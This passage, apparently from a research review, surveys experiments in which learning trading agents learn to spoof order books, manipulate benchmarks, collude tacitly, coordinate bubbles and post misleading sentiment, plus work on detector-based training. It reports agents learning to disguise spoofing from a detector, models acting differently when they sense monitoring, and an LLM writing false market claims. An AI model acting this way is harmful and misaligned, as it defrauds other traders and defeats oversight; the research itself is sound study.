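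To confirm that the learner was spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network to detect it. The training data came from a set of 2.6 million sequences of 20 order actions, each labelled by whether a spoofing program had produced it. The detector scores each sequence between 0 and 1. A fixed set of spoofing rules scored 0.842 on average, a fixed set of honest rules scored 0.000, and the learner scored 0.755.

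Spoofing multiplied the learner's profit by hundreds, but added only a few per cent in Wang and Wellman's market. Much of the difference comes from the ten fast traders, which reacted mechanically to the book and never changed their behaviour, however much they lost. When the learner placed bids for 2,500 shares, nine of the ten lost an average of $757,000 each per day. A real firm would surely switch off a program that lost that much. Byrd had also checked beforehand that the available actions allowed profitable spoofing. The experiment therefore shows that a simple agent seeking only profit can learn to spoof, but not how strong the incentive would be in a real market.

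Byrd's figures also show that little of the money lost to spoofing becomes the spoofer's profit. With bids of that size, the ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day, while the spoofer made $62,000. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand other traders, who gained just by trading at the distorted prices.

### How ordinary orders add up to a spoof

Byrd's result concerns one program in one market. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, derived a more general condition. They consider a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the spread, which is the gap between the bid and the ask. At each step, the market maker's algorithm can post an ordinary or a large order at the best price, trade immediately, or do nothing. Any order that nobody has accepted by the next step expires. The reward for each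 step is

change in wealth − α × (inventory)²

Inventory is the number of units the market maker holds, and α measures its aversion to the risk of holding them. The penalty per step is 4α for holding two units and 9α for holding three.

How quickly an order trades depends on which side of the book is fuller. Cartea and colleagues used Nasdaq data from April 2023 to estimate the chance that an order at the best price would trade within five seconds. For shares in Cisco, the results were:

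| State of the order book | Sell order trades | Buy order trades |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sell orders | 6.7% | 18.5% |
| Balanced | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Mostly buy orders | 17.7% | 7.1% |

Suppose the algorithm is trying to sell the two Cisco shares it holds, and the order book contains mostly sell orders. If it posts a sell order now, the chance of a trade is 6.7 per cent. If it first posts a large buy order, which adds to the buy side of the book, a sell order at the next step has a 17.7 per cent chance. Cartea and colleagues define spoofing as a large order on one side followed by an order on the other, each of which is an ordinary action for a market maker.

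Their main theorem requires two things of the market:

- Sell orders trade more readily as the book shifts towards buy orders, and buy orders trade more readily as it shifts towards sell orders.
- When buy orders dominate, a sell order is more likely to trade than a buy order. When sell orders dominate, the reverse is true.

If both requirements hold and large orders can unbalance the order book, the best strategy includes spoofing for a range of values of α. Any algorithm that finds the best strategy for a value in that range will spoof. The Cisco figures meet both requirements, and Cartea and colleagues found such a range for every stock they considered.

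The value of α matters because someone may accept the large buy order. In the example, the chance of this is 18.5 per cent, and it would leave the algorithm with three shares when it was trying to hold none. If α is very high, the algorithm sells its shares immediately at whatever price it can get. If α is lower, it posts a sell order and waits. If α is lower still, it risks starting with a large buy order, which begins the spoof. A market maker that tolerates more of this risk will therefore spoof more often. A firm would normally choose α to control its risk, probably without thinking about manipulation, but the value it chooses can determine whether its algorithm spoofs.

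The algorithm sometimes benefits when its large order trades. It buys at the bid and, because it has tilted the book, can probably soon sell at the ask and keep the spread. Cartea and colleagues examined one situation in detail. With Amazon's figures, spoofing was optimal only where the algorithm was better off if its large order traded, whereas the usual spoofer hopes to cancel. With Cisco's, spoofing was also optimal in some cases where the algorithm was better off if the order did not trade. Narrower spreads reduce the range of α that leads to spoofing, because the algorithm has less to gain from trading through limit orders.

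There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the theorem describes the best strategy, which a particular program may never find. Second, the estimates come mostly from times when the book was uneven for other reasons, such as real news. Traders may respond differently to an imbalance that one algorithm has created, especially if it does so repeatedly. Wang and Wellman's results suggest that traders would become more careful but would keep reading the book.

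### Manipulation that needs no followers

An agent can also profit without misleading anyone when large orders move the price less than in proportion to their size, one of the cases that Huberman and Stanzl identified. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether a learning agent could exploit this. Their agent made 21 trades in each round and had to finish with no shares. It used deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace the table used in Q-learning, and it observed only the time, the price and its own holdings. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy in the first 20 trades and sell everything in the last one.

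They then tested this strategy on 1,000 new simulated price paths. When random price movements were small, it made a modest but statistically clear profit. When they were at the level estimated from Microsoft's shares, more than five times the middle level tested, the profit was indistinguishable from luck. The same was true of strategies calculated with full knowledge of how the market worked.

Volatility makes the profit hard to detect, but it doesn't reduce the average profit here because random rises and falls cancel out. At the highest volatility, the result of a single round trip with the simplest calculated strategy typically varied by about a hundred times the average gain. A trader would need tens of thousands of round trips to be confident that the strategy worked.

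Tsaknaki and colleagues also compared the agent with a traditional method, which estimates how orders move prices and then calculates the best trades. With 500 samples, the traditional method lost money on average, even though it started from the correct type of formula. With the same amount of data, the learning agent made a profit at moderate volatility. An agent can therefore exploit price impact that its owner has not managed to measure.

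The design of the reward weakens this evidence, however. According to the paper's formula, the agent earns the price times the quantity it buys at each step, minus a trading cost. This encourages it to buy regardless of what happens later, and it then has to sell because it must finish with no shares. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent learned to sell first. The agent did learn a profitable manipulation, but this reward may have steered it there more directly than one based on trading profit would have.

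This kind of profit is impossible in some markets. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, studies automated market makers, which are common in cryptocurrency trading and set prices by a fixed formula. In Aldridge's model, the effect of a trader's own orders cancels out over a round trip, so the trader can profit only by trading ahead of predictable trend-followers.

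Benchmark manipulation does not require followers or an unusual pattern of price impact. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) simulated a market in which one trader also had a stake in a benchmark based on the market's prices. All the traders, including the manipulator, used zero-intelligence strategies. A later version, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), added manipulators that developed their strategies through deep reinforcement learning.

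In both versions, the manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained more from the benchmark. The traders as a group also did worse in the market, and anyone with the opposite stake in the benchmark would lose too. The worked example of cash-settled contracts followed the same pattern.

This is in one way stronger evidence than Byrd's, because the result does not depend on traders repeatedly being deceived by the same trick. The other traders ignored the order book, so the manipulator had no one to deceive. The manipulator did need a stake in the benchmark, which the researchers gave it. A firm that rewards its agent for the performance of the whole portfolio could give it such a stake without intending manipulation, which would make laws that depend on intent hard to apply.

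### What replayed prices leave out

The agents that learned to manipulate in these experiments all trained in markets that responded to their orders, unlike the recorded prices used in backtesting. Suppose the record shows a bid of $10.00 and an ask of $10.03, followed a second later by $10.01 and $10.04. If an agent in training posts a very large bid at the first moment, the next prices are still $10.01 and $10.04, because the bid attracts no buyers. If the agent pays a fee for each order, spoofing loses money, and the agent learns to avoid it as it trains.

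Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of agent on about two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. They called one type a manipulator. It could not move prices, so they made it behave somewhat like a manipulator by giving it a bonus whenever it changed its position. They meant the bonus to imitate front-running (trading ahead of other people's orders) and wash trading (trading with oneself to create false activity).

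In a pilot, the manipulator had the fewest periods of heavy losses, but they lasted the longest. Aldridge and colleagues suggest that regulators might watch for unusually high turnover if further tests confirm the pattern. But this agent was rewarded for trading often, and its trades couldn't affect prices. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence of whether an agent rewarded only for profit would start to manipulate.

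A firm's agents could still learn to spoof from historical data if developers use the data to build a simulator that responds to the agents' orders. For example, the simulator could use estimates like Cartea and colleagues', which come from historical data, to make sell orders trade faster when the buying side is fuller.

Developers also have good reason to want a simulated market that responds to an agent's orders, since an agent trained on fixed prices will underestimate the cost of its own large orders. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, trained agents in a simulated market where their orders moved prices, to see whether they would learn to allow for this. The agents behaved broadly like a fully informed rational investor, though not always to the same degree. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained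 a market maker among simulated traders. Their aim was better market making, but some of the simulated traders responded to imbalances in the order book, and spoofing relies on that response.

The accuracy of price impact in such a simulator therefore matters for safety as well as for profit. If an agent learns a form of manipulation that is profitable only in the simulator, it will try to manipulate the real market and lose the firm money. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for the price impact that emerges in models that generate artificial order-book activity.

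The other way to learn how other traders react is to keep learning while trading real money. The agent loses money on its mistakes, and volatility may hide the profit from slow schemes such as the one Tsaknaki and colleagues studied. Spoofing gives much faster feedback. An algorithm that acts every five seconds makes 4,680 decisions in a 6.5-hour trading day and more than 45,000 in ten trading days. Noise therefore probably offers less protection against spoofing than against a pump and dump that takes hours.

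### Training an agent not to spoof

The simplest safeguard is to restrict what an agent can do. When Byrd's learner could only trade immediately, it could not spoof but still made money on average. However, this restriction is useless for a market maker, whose business is posting orders and replacing them as prices change.

Byrd therefore tried two ways of using the spoofing detector during training, while leaving all the actions available. The first reduces the agent's reward when it closes a profitable position. The program multiplies the profit by 1 minus the detector's score, so a $1,000 profit after a sequence that scores 0.9 counts as $100. The second makes the agent less likely to choose actions that look like spoofing. Before each decision, the program adds each possible action to the agent's recent history and uses the detector to score the result.

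| Trader | Profit per day | Spoofing score | Loss per day for each fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Learner limited to immediate trades | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Learner with adjusted choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

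The last column gives the average for nine of the ten fast traders. It leaves out the one with the quickest connection to the exchange, and that trader lost less or made money.

Both methods reduced the spoofing score by more than 90 per cent, and the agent kept about a third of its profit. The methods also eliminated some rare but enormous losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when other traders accepted the agent's spoof orders. Byrd concludes that the agent remained profitable without learning to spoof.

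The last column of the table gives a reason for doubt. With the retrained agents in the market, each fast trader still lost around $85,000 a day, about 50 times as much as when the learner could make only immediate trades. Some of this loss may result from larger orders rather than manipulation. But the agents may also have found other ways to mislead the fast traders, which the detector missed because it was trained on Byrd's hand-written spoofing program. Byrd acknowledges that the method can discourage only behaviour that the detector recognises.

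Another weakness of reducing the reward is that it shrinks the profit from spoofing but never turns it into a loss. A spoof that earns $60,000 and gets a detector score of 0.755 still counts as $14,700, far more than the limited learner earned in a day. The method works only when the score is close to 1. A fixed fine, like the one Martínez-Miranda and colleagues imposed, can make even a spoof with a middling score unprofitable, but it also penalises honest trades that look suspicious.

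Byrd recommends using several detectors together. Keeping one of them out of training would probably also help. Byrd cites later work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent, trained against a detector, learned to disguise its orders as market making. If a firm trains an agent against its only detector, a low score may mean that the agent has stopped spoofing or that it has learned to hide the spoofing. A detector kept out of training could help distinguish the two. Any detector that examines only orders would also miss an agent that moves prices by writing posts, a possibility Byrd studied in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*.

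A firm can take some precautions without a detector. Before training, it can check whether its data meet Cartea and colleagues' conditions. If they do, it can test how the agent behaves at different values of α. It can also run the finished agent in a simulator twice, once with traders who read the order book and once without them. If most of the profit disappears in the second run, the firm should find out what the agent was doing to those traders.

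In Byrd's market, training the agent not to spoof reduced its profit by about two-thirds, so a firm that looked only at profit would prefer the agent that spoofed.

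## Simulations with several learning traders

If several firms deploy learning agents, each agent must adapt to others that are also learning. Competition among the agents might protect other investors because, as in Kumar and Seppi's model, rivals pursuing the same profit reduce it. That protection disappears if the agents learn to hold back or to time their trades together.

### What speculators gain by holding back

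Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning agents would learn to restrain their trading. Their simulated market extends Kyle's model. In each period, traders exchange a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. The agents are two speculators who know exactly what it will be worth. There are also noise traders, as well as investors who ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price is low. The market maker sets the price to limit both its inventory and its pricing errors.

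Each speculator's buying raises the price the other pays. Suppose most traders expect an asset to be worth $10, but the speculators know it is worth $11.20, and each share bought raises the price by $0.0001.

| Speculators' behaviour | Shares each buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $10.80 | $1,600 |
| Both act as a cartel | 3,000 | $10.60 | $1,800 |
| One cheats on the cartel | 4,500 (cheat) and 3,000 | $10.75 | $2,025 (cheat) and $1,350 |

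The competitive outcome is a Nash equilibrium, so neither speculator can gain by changing only its own order. Each would earn 12.5 per cent more in a cartel, but either could then make an extra $225 by cheating, which would cost the other $450.

Dou and colleagues score each outcome by how much of the cartel's extra profit the speculators obtain:

score = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

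A profit of $1,750 each would score 0.75 in the example.

The simulated agents see the last period's price, what the last asset turned out to be worth, and what the current one is worth. Each agent chooses among 15 order sizes, and its table has 46,500 entries. The agents cannot see each other's orders or communicate, and each agent's reward is its own trading profit. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until no agent's strategy had changed for a million periods. With little noise trading and many investors who ignored news, the agents scored about 0.75 on average and earned about 10 per cent more than the competitive profit.

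### Collusion enforced through prices

Nobody in this market can see who placed an order, but if the price moves further than expected when both speculators hold back, one of them has probably traded too much. Under a price-trigger strategy, the speculators respond to such a move by competing for a while before they hold back again. In the example, two periods of competition would cost a speculator who cheated $400, more than the $225 gained by cheating.

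To test whether the trained agents had learned such a strategy, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the agents. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of an agent's usual trade produced no response on average. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent led the agents to trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that. A price-trigger strategy produces this pattern because any move beyond the threshold sets off the same response.

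Dou and colleagues also forced one agent to place a larger order for one period. That agent profited at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. In the most convincing test, the researchers hid the previous period's price from the agents, and the agents' score fell to zero.

Early in training, the agents often trade at random, and large orders earn the most against an opponent trading at random. As random choices become rarer, both agents place large orders, worsen the price for each other, and lower their estimates of what large orders earn. Eventually, they estimate that small orders earn more after a moderate price move. When both agents place small orders, the next price move is also moderate, so the same situation recurs and keeps rewarding small orders. After a big price move, large orders remain the best choice, which works as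 a punishment even though the agents do not reason about cheating.

### Collusion from a learning bias

When noise trading is heavy, a speculator can infer little from the price about what the other speculator did, and the price-trigger strategy stops working. The agents still earned more than the competitive profit, because they had learned to avoid large orders.

A learning agent's underestimates of what large orders earn last longer than its overestimates. If the agent buys heavily while the noise traders are also buying, it may pay far too much. It then lowers its estimate of what a large order earns and seldom tries one again, so the estimate stays too low. If the noise traders are selling instead, the agent makes an unusually large profit and raises its estimate too far, but it keeps placing large orders, and later results correct the mistake.

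Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more in this market too. The other agent did not react, so the first was not punished for trading more. It made a larger profit but returned to its usual orders in the next period, because its table still undervalued large orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence".

When few investors ignored news, the same bias prevailed at every noise level. Speculators in such a market have to trade so cautiously to protect their information that noise dominates the price even when there is little of it. The agents' score was high when noise was low or high, and lower in between.

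Two more experiments support this account. Making the agents care less about future profits weakened price-trigger collusion, which depends on later punishment, but barely affected the learning bias. Increasing the number of speculators, up to nine, generally weakened both kinds of collusion.

The amount of noise also affects who loses money to the colluding agents. With little noise, each agent earned about 54 per period, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108 in total. With heavy noise, the agents earned about the same, but 20 of their combined profit came from noise traders and 88 from the investors who ignored news.

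Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is mainly an objection to the word, since other investors lose money whatever we call it. The objection is stronger against the learning bias, because an agent that wrongly avoids large orders is not coordinating with anyone. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that an influential earlier study of pricing algorithms would not count this as collusion. They define collusion by its results, so agents collude if they earn more than they would by competing and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense.

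Both forms of collusion make prices less accurate. In the example, the asset is worth $11.20, and the cartel leaves its price at $10.60 instead of $10.80.

### Inflating a price together

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, is about manipulation. It describes a market with positive-feedback traders, a few informed speculators, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but lack the means to eliminate it.

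Here the agents have a planning module that predicts how their current actions will affect the situations they face later. Ordinary Q-learning agents learn about delayed effects only through repeated experience. An agent that plans can more easily identify that buying at a high price today may be worthwhile because it will attract trend-followers tomorrow.

According to Goldstein, the agents learned to buy together when the asset's underlying value rises, pushing the price well above that value. They then sell together, and the price falls back to the underlying value. They profit at the expense of the positive-feedback traders who followed the rise. The agents can also do this in reverse, by driving the price too low.

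Coordinating on a bubble is harder than coordinating on small orders. One obstacle is time inconsistency, where a plan that suits everyone at the start no longer suits them later. For example, two speculators might each hold 10,000 shares at an inflated price of $12, with each share sold lowering the price by $0.0001. If they sell at the same time, the price falls to $10 and each receives an average of $11 a share. If one sells first, it averages $11.50 a share and the other averages $10.50. Each can therefore gain $5,000 by selling just before the other, and if both expect this, the bubble may never form.

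The other obstacle is that the punishment for cheating early is weak. Speculators can punish a cheat by selling and letting the price collapse, which is costly for anyone still holding shares at an inflated price. But if one speculator fails to buy its portion early on, no large bubble forms and the price is still close to the asset's underlying value, so a sell-off does little harm.

According to Dou, the agents overcame both obstacles with "compounded price-trigger rules". A simplified version might use one trigger while the price is rising and another near the peak. The agents would abandon the bubble if the price rose too slowly, and would all sell at once and compete for some time afterwards if it fell too early. An agent that cheated at either stage would lose its share of future bubbles as well as the current one.

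When feedback trading was strong, the agents learned to create bubbles without communicating. Goldstein reports that prices became more volatile and fragile, but gives no profit figures to compare with trading costs. The size of the incentive is therefore less clear than in the collusion study.

Mizuta's simulation showed that one program could discover how to exploit trend-followers. With several agents, none has to be large to move the price. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual Jackson Hole symposium, points out that this makes a pump and dump harder to detect. Investigators may look for one trader whose orders explain the price movement, and there may not be one.

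### Whether language models coordinate

The agents in both studies use forms of Q-learning. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares Q-learning agents with language models in a game about withdrawing money from a mutual fund. Every investor should withdraw when the fund's investments are weak and stay when they are strong. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

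In this middle range, the Q-learning agents settled on a shared cut-off, below which they all withdrew and above which they all stayed. The language models made different predictions about what the others would do, so some withdrew and some stayed. Their choices became more consistent when each model received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, because this made their predictions about one another more similar.

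The Q-learning agents had a different weakness. When the fund sometimes defaulted, they withdrew too often, even from strong funds, because they had learned from a few heavy losses to avoid staying. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect and liken it to the learning bias that Dou and colleagues found. That bias raised the profits of Dou and colleagues' speculators by stopping them from competing, but here it left the fund's investors worse off.

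These results suggest that language models may be worse than Q-learning agents at tacit collusion. The evidence is weak, though, because the game involves no trading and does not test whether language models would learn to punish one another over many rounds. Anand and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models that repeatedly set prices did learn to collude. Agents that can send messages have another way to coordinate.

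### How language models affect prices

Language models may trade alike without coordinating at all. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they measured the part of its trades that the gap between the price and the asset's fair value could not explain. If these residual trades vary by σ² for each of N models and have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

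(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more models join the market, because independent errors cancel out, but the second does not. By their estimates, the variance is 0.021 for one model and cannot fall below 0.010 however many models trade. The correlation was higher between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so a market with many suppliers could still have this problem.

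Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which the asset's fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They told the language models the fair value. As language models replaced random traders, prices followed the fair value more closely. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and fair value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

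In another version, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error reached five to seven times that in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were neutral.

A manipulator who could plant one convincing story in such a market might therefore influence many traders at once. But the experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because the comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, every agent saw the comments in every round, and no other source contradicted them. The models were also well behind the best available in late 2026. Stronger models might be better at spotting a false story, but the correlation results suggest that if they were fooled,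 they would be more likely to all make the same mistake.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) found that language models were worse than people at reaching a competitive price. They repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, in which buyers and sellers each know only their own valuation of a good. Competition should lead to six trades at about $2.00. The table shows how widely prices varied around $2.00, as a percentage of that price, and the share of possible gains from trade that the traders realised.

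| Traders | Price variation, round 1 | Price variation, round 5 | Gains realised, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time without closing a deal. They averaged 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round.

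These results differ from those of Ross and colleagues largely because of the set-up. Ross and colleagues told their agents the fair value and compared them with random traders. In Smith's market, the agents had to discover the price by bargaining and were compared with people.

Struski and colleagues conclude that prices away from the competitive level are weak evidence of collusion between language models, because the models may be trading badly. Investigators would need stronger evidence, such as the tests that Dou and colleagues ran. If agents compete harder in response to a small disturbance, and stop colluding when they can't see earlier prices, incompetence is unlikely to explain their behavior.

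### From the laboratory to the market

Goldstein argues that laboratory results should carry over to real markets more reliably for AI agents than for people, because the agents cannot tell whether they are in a laboratory or a real market. This is a fair point about the Q-learning agents in these studies, because their tables contain prices, values and order sizes but don't record whether the market is a test.

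Simulator tests are much less convincing for language models. Brunnermeier cites controlled experiments in which some models behaved differently when there were signs that someone was testing or monitoring them. As Brunnermeier notes, the experiments were designed to provoke this behaviour, so they show that it is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use. Still, a language-model agent that passes a firm's tests in a simulator could behave differently when it trades real money.

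Even if an agent cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market, the two may work differently. The agents in the collusion study took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on their strategies. At one period per second in a 6.5-hour trading day, that is between about three and a half years and more than 8,000 years. Dou and colleagues accept that training agents in live markets is impractical, and say that firms often train them in simulators instead.

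In the study, the speculators' agents trained together from the start, which rival firms' agents do not normally do. Each firm would probably train its agent against copies of itself or imitations of its rivals. A strategy that depends on how one opponent responds might fail against another. This objection is weaker if competing firms buy similar agents or simulators from the same supplier, or if their agents keep learning after deployment.

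The results held under several changes to the design. Agents still colluded when the market maker also used Q-learning, and price-trigger collusion became stronger when the agents could see more of the market's history. But the results don't show how often agents from separate firms would collude.

### When people cannot understand the agents

Brunnermeier considers what happens if AI traders understand people much better than people understand them. Economists usually study asymmetric information, in which one side knows facts that the other does not. For example, a used-car seller may know that the brakes are faulty, but the buyer understands what faulty brakes are. Under asymmetric understanding, one side can predict how the other will respond, while the other keeps misreading the first because it cannot translate the first side's reasoning into its own concepts.

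Brunnermeier's example is a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 game of Go. Expert commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but they later worked out why it was strong, which ended the asymmetry for that move.

A system that people cannot explain does not necessarily create this problem. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before scientists explained how it worked, but its effects were stable and it did not adapt to the people studying it. Two AI traders that cannot predict each other do not create the asymmetry either, since neither understands the other.

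Brunnermeier expects asymmetric understanding to make prices in financial markets harder to interpret. People would then be less willing to trade against a price movement, because they couldn't tell whether it reflected real information. This would help agents that create bubbles, since the bubbles in Dou's market last only because arbitrageurs cannot eliminate them.

Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks. The collusion study gives some reason for optimism. Dou and colleagues explained the collusion between AI traders, which Brunnermeier calls "non-explainable", by disturbing the market and hiding information from the agents. A firm can run similar tests on its own agent in a simulator. If the agent trades more aggressively after an unexpected price movement, and loses money in the short term by doing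 so, the firm has reason to investigate. Larger models would be harder to study this way, and a firm normally can't test its rivals' agents.

### Designing markets that are harder to exploit

Some of Brunnermeier's remedies do not require anyone to understand the agents. One is to create separate venues, one for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI venue malfunctioned, people could still trade on the other. They would also keep their trading skills, which they might lose in a market run entirely by machines.

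Separation leaves each venue with fewer traders, so buyers and sellers find it harder to trade and share risks. It might also help manipulators, because a given order moves the price further in a thin market, and Dou and colleagues found more collusion when there were fewer speculators. But agents on the AI venue would have fewer human trend-followers to exploit, unless people on the slower venue copied the AI venue's prices.

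Frequent batch auctions target collusion more directly. The exchange collects orders for a short time and then matches them all at a single price, instead of matching each order on arrival. Brunnermeier also suggests randomising the time of each auction and publishing less detailed market data. These measures would make it harder for an agent to tell that another has deviated and delay any punishment.

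The experiment in which collusion disappeared when agents could not see the last price supports this approach. But Dou and colleagues warn that restricting agents' memory or complexity could strengthen the learning bias even as it prevents price-trigger collusion. The effect of a measure probably depends heavily on where it adds uncertainty. Making other traders' behaviour harder to observe should weaken punishment, but making profits more random could teach agents to avoid competitive orders. Regulators could test auction designs for both effects before adopting them.

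Brunnermeier also proposes requiring a mix of AI architectures, citing the differences that Anand and colleagues found between Q-learning agents and language models. Buying language models from different companies might not be enough, given how similarly the models traded in Ross and colleagues' experiments. Another proposal is to hold firms liable for outcomes, so that nobody would have to prove that their agents had agreed to anything.

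Brunnermeier has more doubts about circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price movement. They have helped to contain past crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening and decide whether to buy. But an agent could exploit a published halt rule by triggering a halt to stop its rivals from trading, or by taking a position that will profit when the market reopens. Traders may also rush to sell as the price nears the limit, which makes a halt more likely.

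A kill switch, which shuts off all AI trading, could do more damage than the behaviour it is meant to stop. Some firms would have made a risky trade but not the second trade meant to offset it. Others would face sudden demands for collateral. Most of the market's buyers and sellers could disappear, because algorithms do most of the market making. If regulators know that using the switch would cause a crisis, they may never use it, so Brunnermeier calls it partly an illusion. Separate venues would make the threat to use the switch more credible, because essential trading could move to the venue that stayed open. That would work only if enough people and money were already there.

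## Experiments with agents that can also write and talk

An agent that can publish posts or send messages has another way to move prices, because other traders may act on what it writes. Researchers have tested such agents in simulated markets and businesses, and the agents often misbehaved. How worrying this is depends on what led them to misbehave.

Misconduct is *prompted* when a person tells the agent to do it, for example to talk up a token and then sell it. It is *rewarded* when training rewards the agent for profit in a setting where breaking the rules raises profit. It is *spontaneous* when nobody asks for it and the experiment includes no training that rewards it. In spontaneous cases, the agent has an ordinary goal, such as making money for a company, and its language model breaks the rules anyway, drawing on what it learned earlier.

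Prompted misconduct shows what a human manipulator could do with an agent. Rewarded or spontaneous misconduct could arise even at a firm that never wanted manipulation. The boundaries between these categories are blurred, since telling an agent to make money at any cost comes close to asking for misconduct.

### A trader that set the tone of its own posts

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd looked for cases where misconduct was rewarded. Byrd replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight shares and one fund through a simulated exchange, then added two programs to the market.

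One agent was a trader trained by deep reinforcement learning. About every 30 seconds, it observed its holdings, its open orders and recent snapshots of the order book, and it produced two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell. The second, between −1 and 1, set the tone of a social media post. Byrd's software turned this second number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and passed it and the latest orders to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, which wrote the post. The trader's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value since its last action. The trader had no information about what either number meant.

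The other program, a follower, traded about once a minute based on the sentiment of recent posts. It took a random sample of them, and a second language model labelled each one positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The follower added up the scores for each label and acted on the highest total. For example, two positive posts scoring 0.9 and 0.6 would outweigh a negative post scoring 0.95, and the follower would buy. The trader's posts were mixed with a large stock of others that Llama had written in advance from the historical orders.

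Byrd ran 180 trials in which the trader could not post and 180 in which it could. The table shows the average profit per day for the nine securities, where each "day" was one hour of trading.

| | Trader cannot post | Trader can post |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | $533 | $803 |
| Follower | −$17.30 | −$19.75 |

The trader's profit rose by half, and the follower's loss grew by 14 per cent. The trader's average profit rose for seven of the nine securities and fell for Google and Palantir. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to use its posts to influence prices in its favour.

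### Where the extra $270 came from

The trader made $270 more when it posted, but the follower lost only about $2.50 more. If the posts caused the gain, nearly all the money must have come from the replayed orders. This could happen if, for instance, the follower's purchases lifted the price slightly and the trader then sold to buyers from the historical record. But unlike real traders, those buyers can't withdraw their bids when the price looks wrong.

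Chance may also explain part of the gain. Results for a single security typically varied by $1,500 to $2,500 around the average. If the trials were independent, a gap of at least $270 in either direction would arise by luck about one time in six. Comparing the same stocks on the same days would be more precise, because much of the variation comes from differences between days. Byrd's other tests also suggest a lot of noise. When Byrd added the follower to the market without letting the trader post, the trader's average profit rose from $164 to $826 on Tesla and fell from $837 to $437 on AMD.

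Byrd tested the posts only on the hours the trader had trained on. Without the follower, the trader averaged about $518 on those hours but only $20 on a later half-hour of the same day. Most of its skill therefore didn't carry over to new data, and its skill at posting might not either.

Higher profit also doesn't prove that the posts were misleading. A trader that buys a share and then praises it may be announcing its real position. A pattern of glowing posts just before the trader sells would be evidence of manipulation. Further trials with posts of random tone would also have helped show whether the trader's choice of tone mattered.

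Finally, the follower could not learn to distrust the posts, and Byrd proposes replacing it with one that can. Wang and Wellman found that when traders could change strategy, spoofing still worked, but on fewer of them. False text can also mislead more sophisticated readers. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, describes a test that refined fake news according to a trading agent's reactions. In that test, 69 per cent of the fake items reached the agent's decision and 27 per cent changed its trade.

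The experiment is therefore suggestive, and a firm shouldn't read much into the 50 per cent figure. Its design is still instructive because the trader's posts became part of its trading strategy with only one extra output and a reward based on profit.

It also shows how an agent can publish falsehoods that nobody chose. The trader chose only the tone of one post, and Llama wrote text that falsely claimed somebody had sold 10,000 shares within minutes and accused other traders of a pump and dump.

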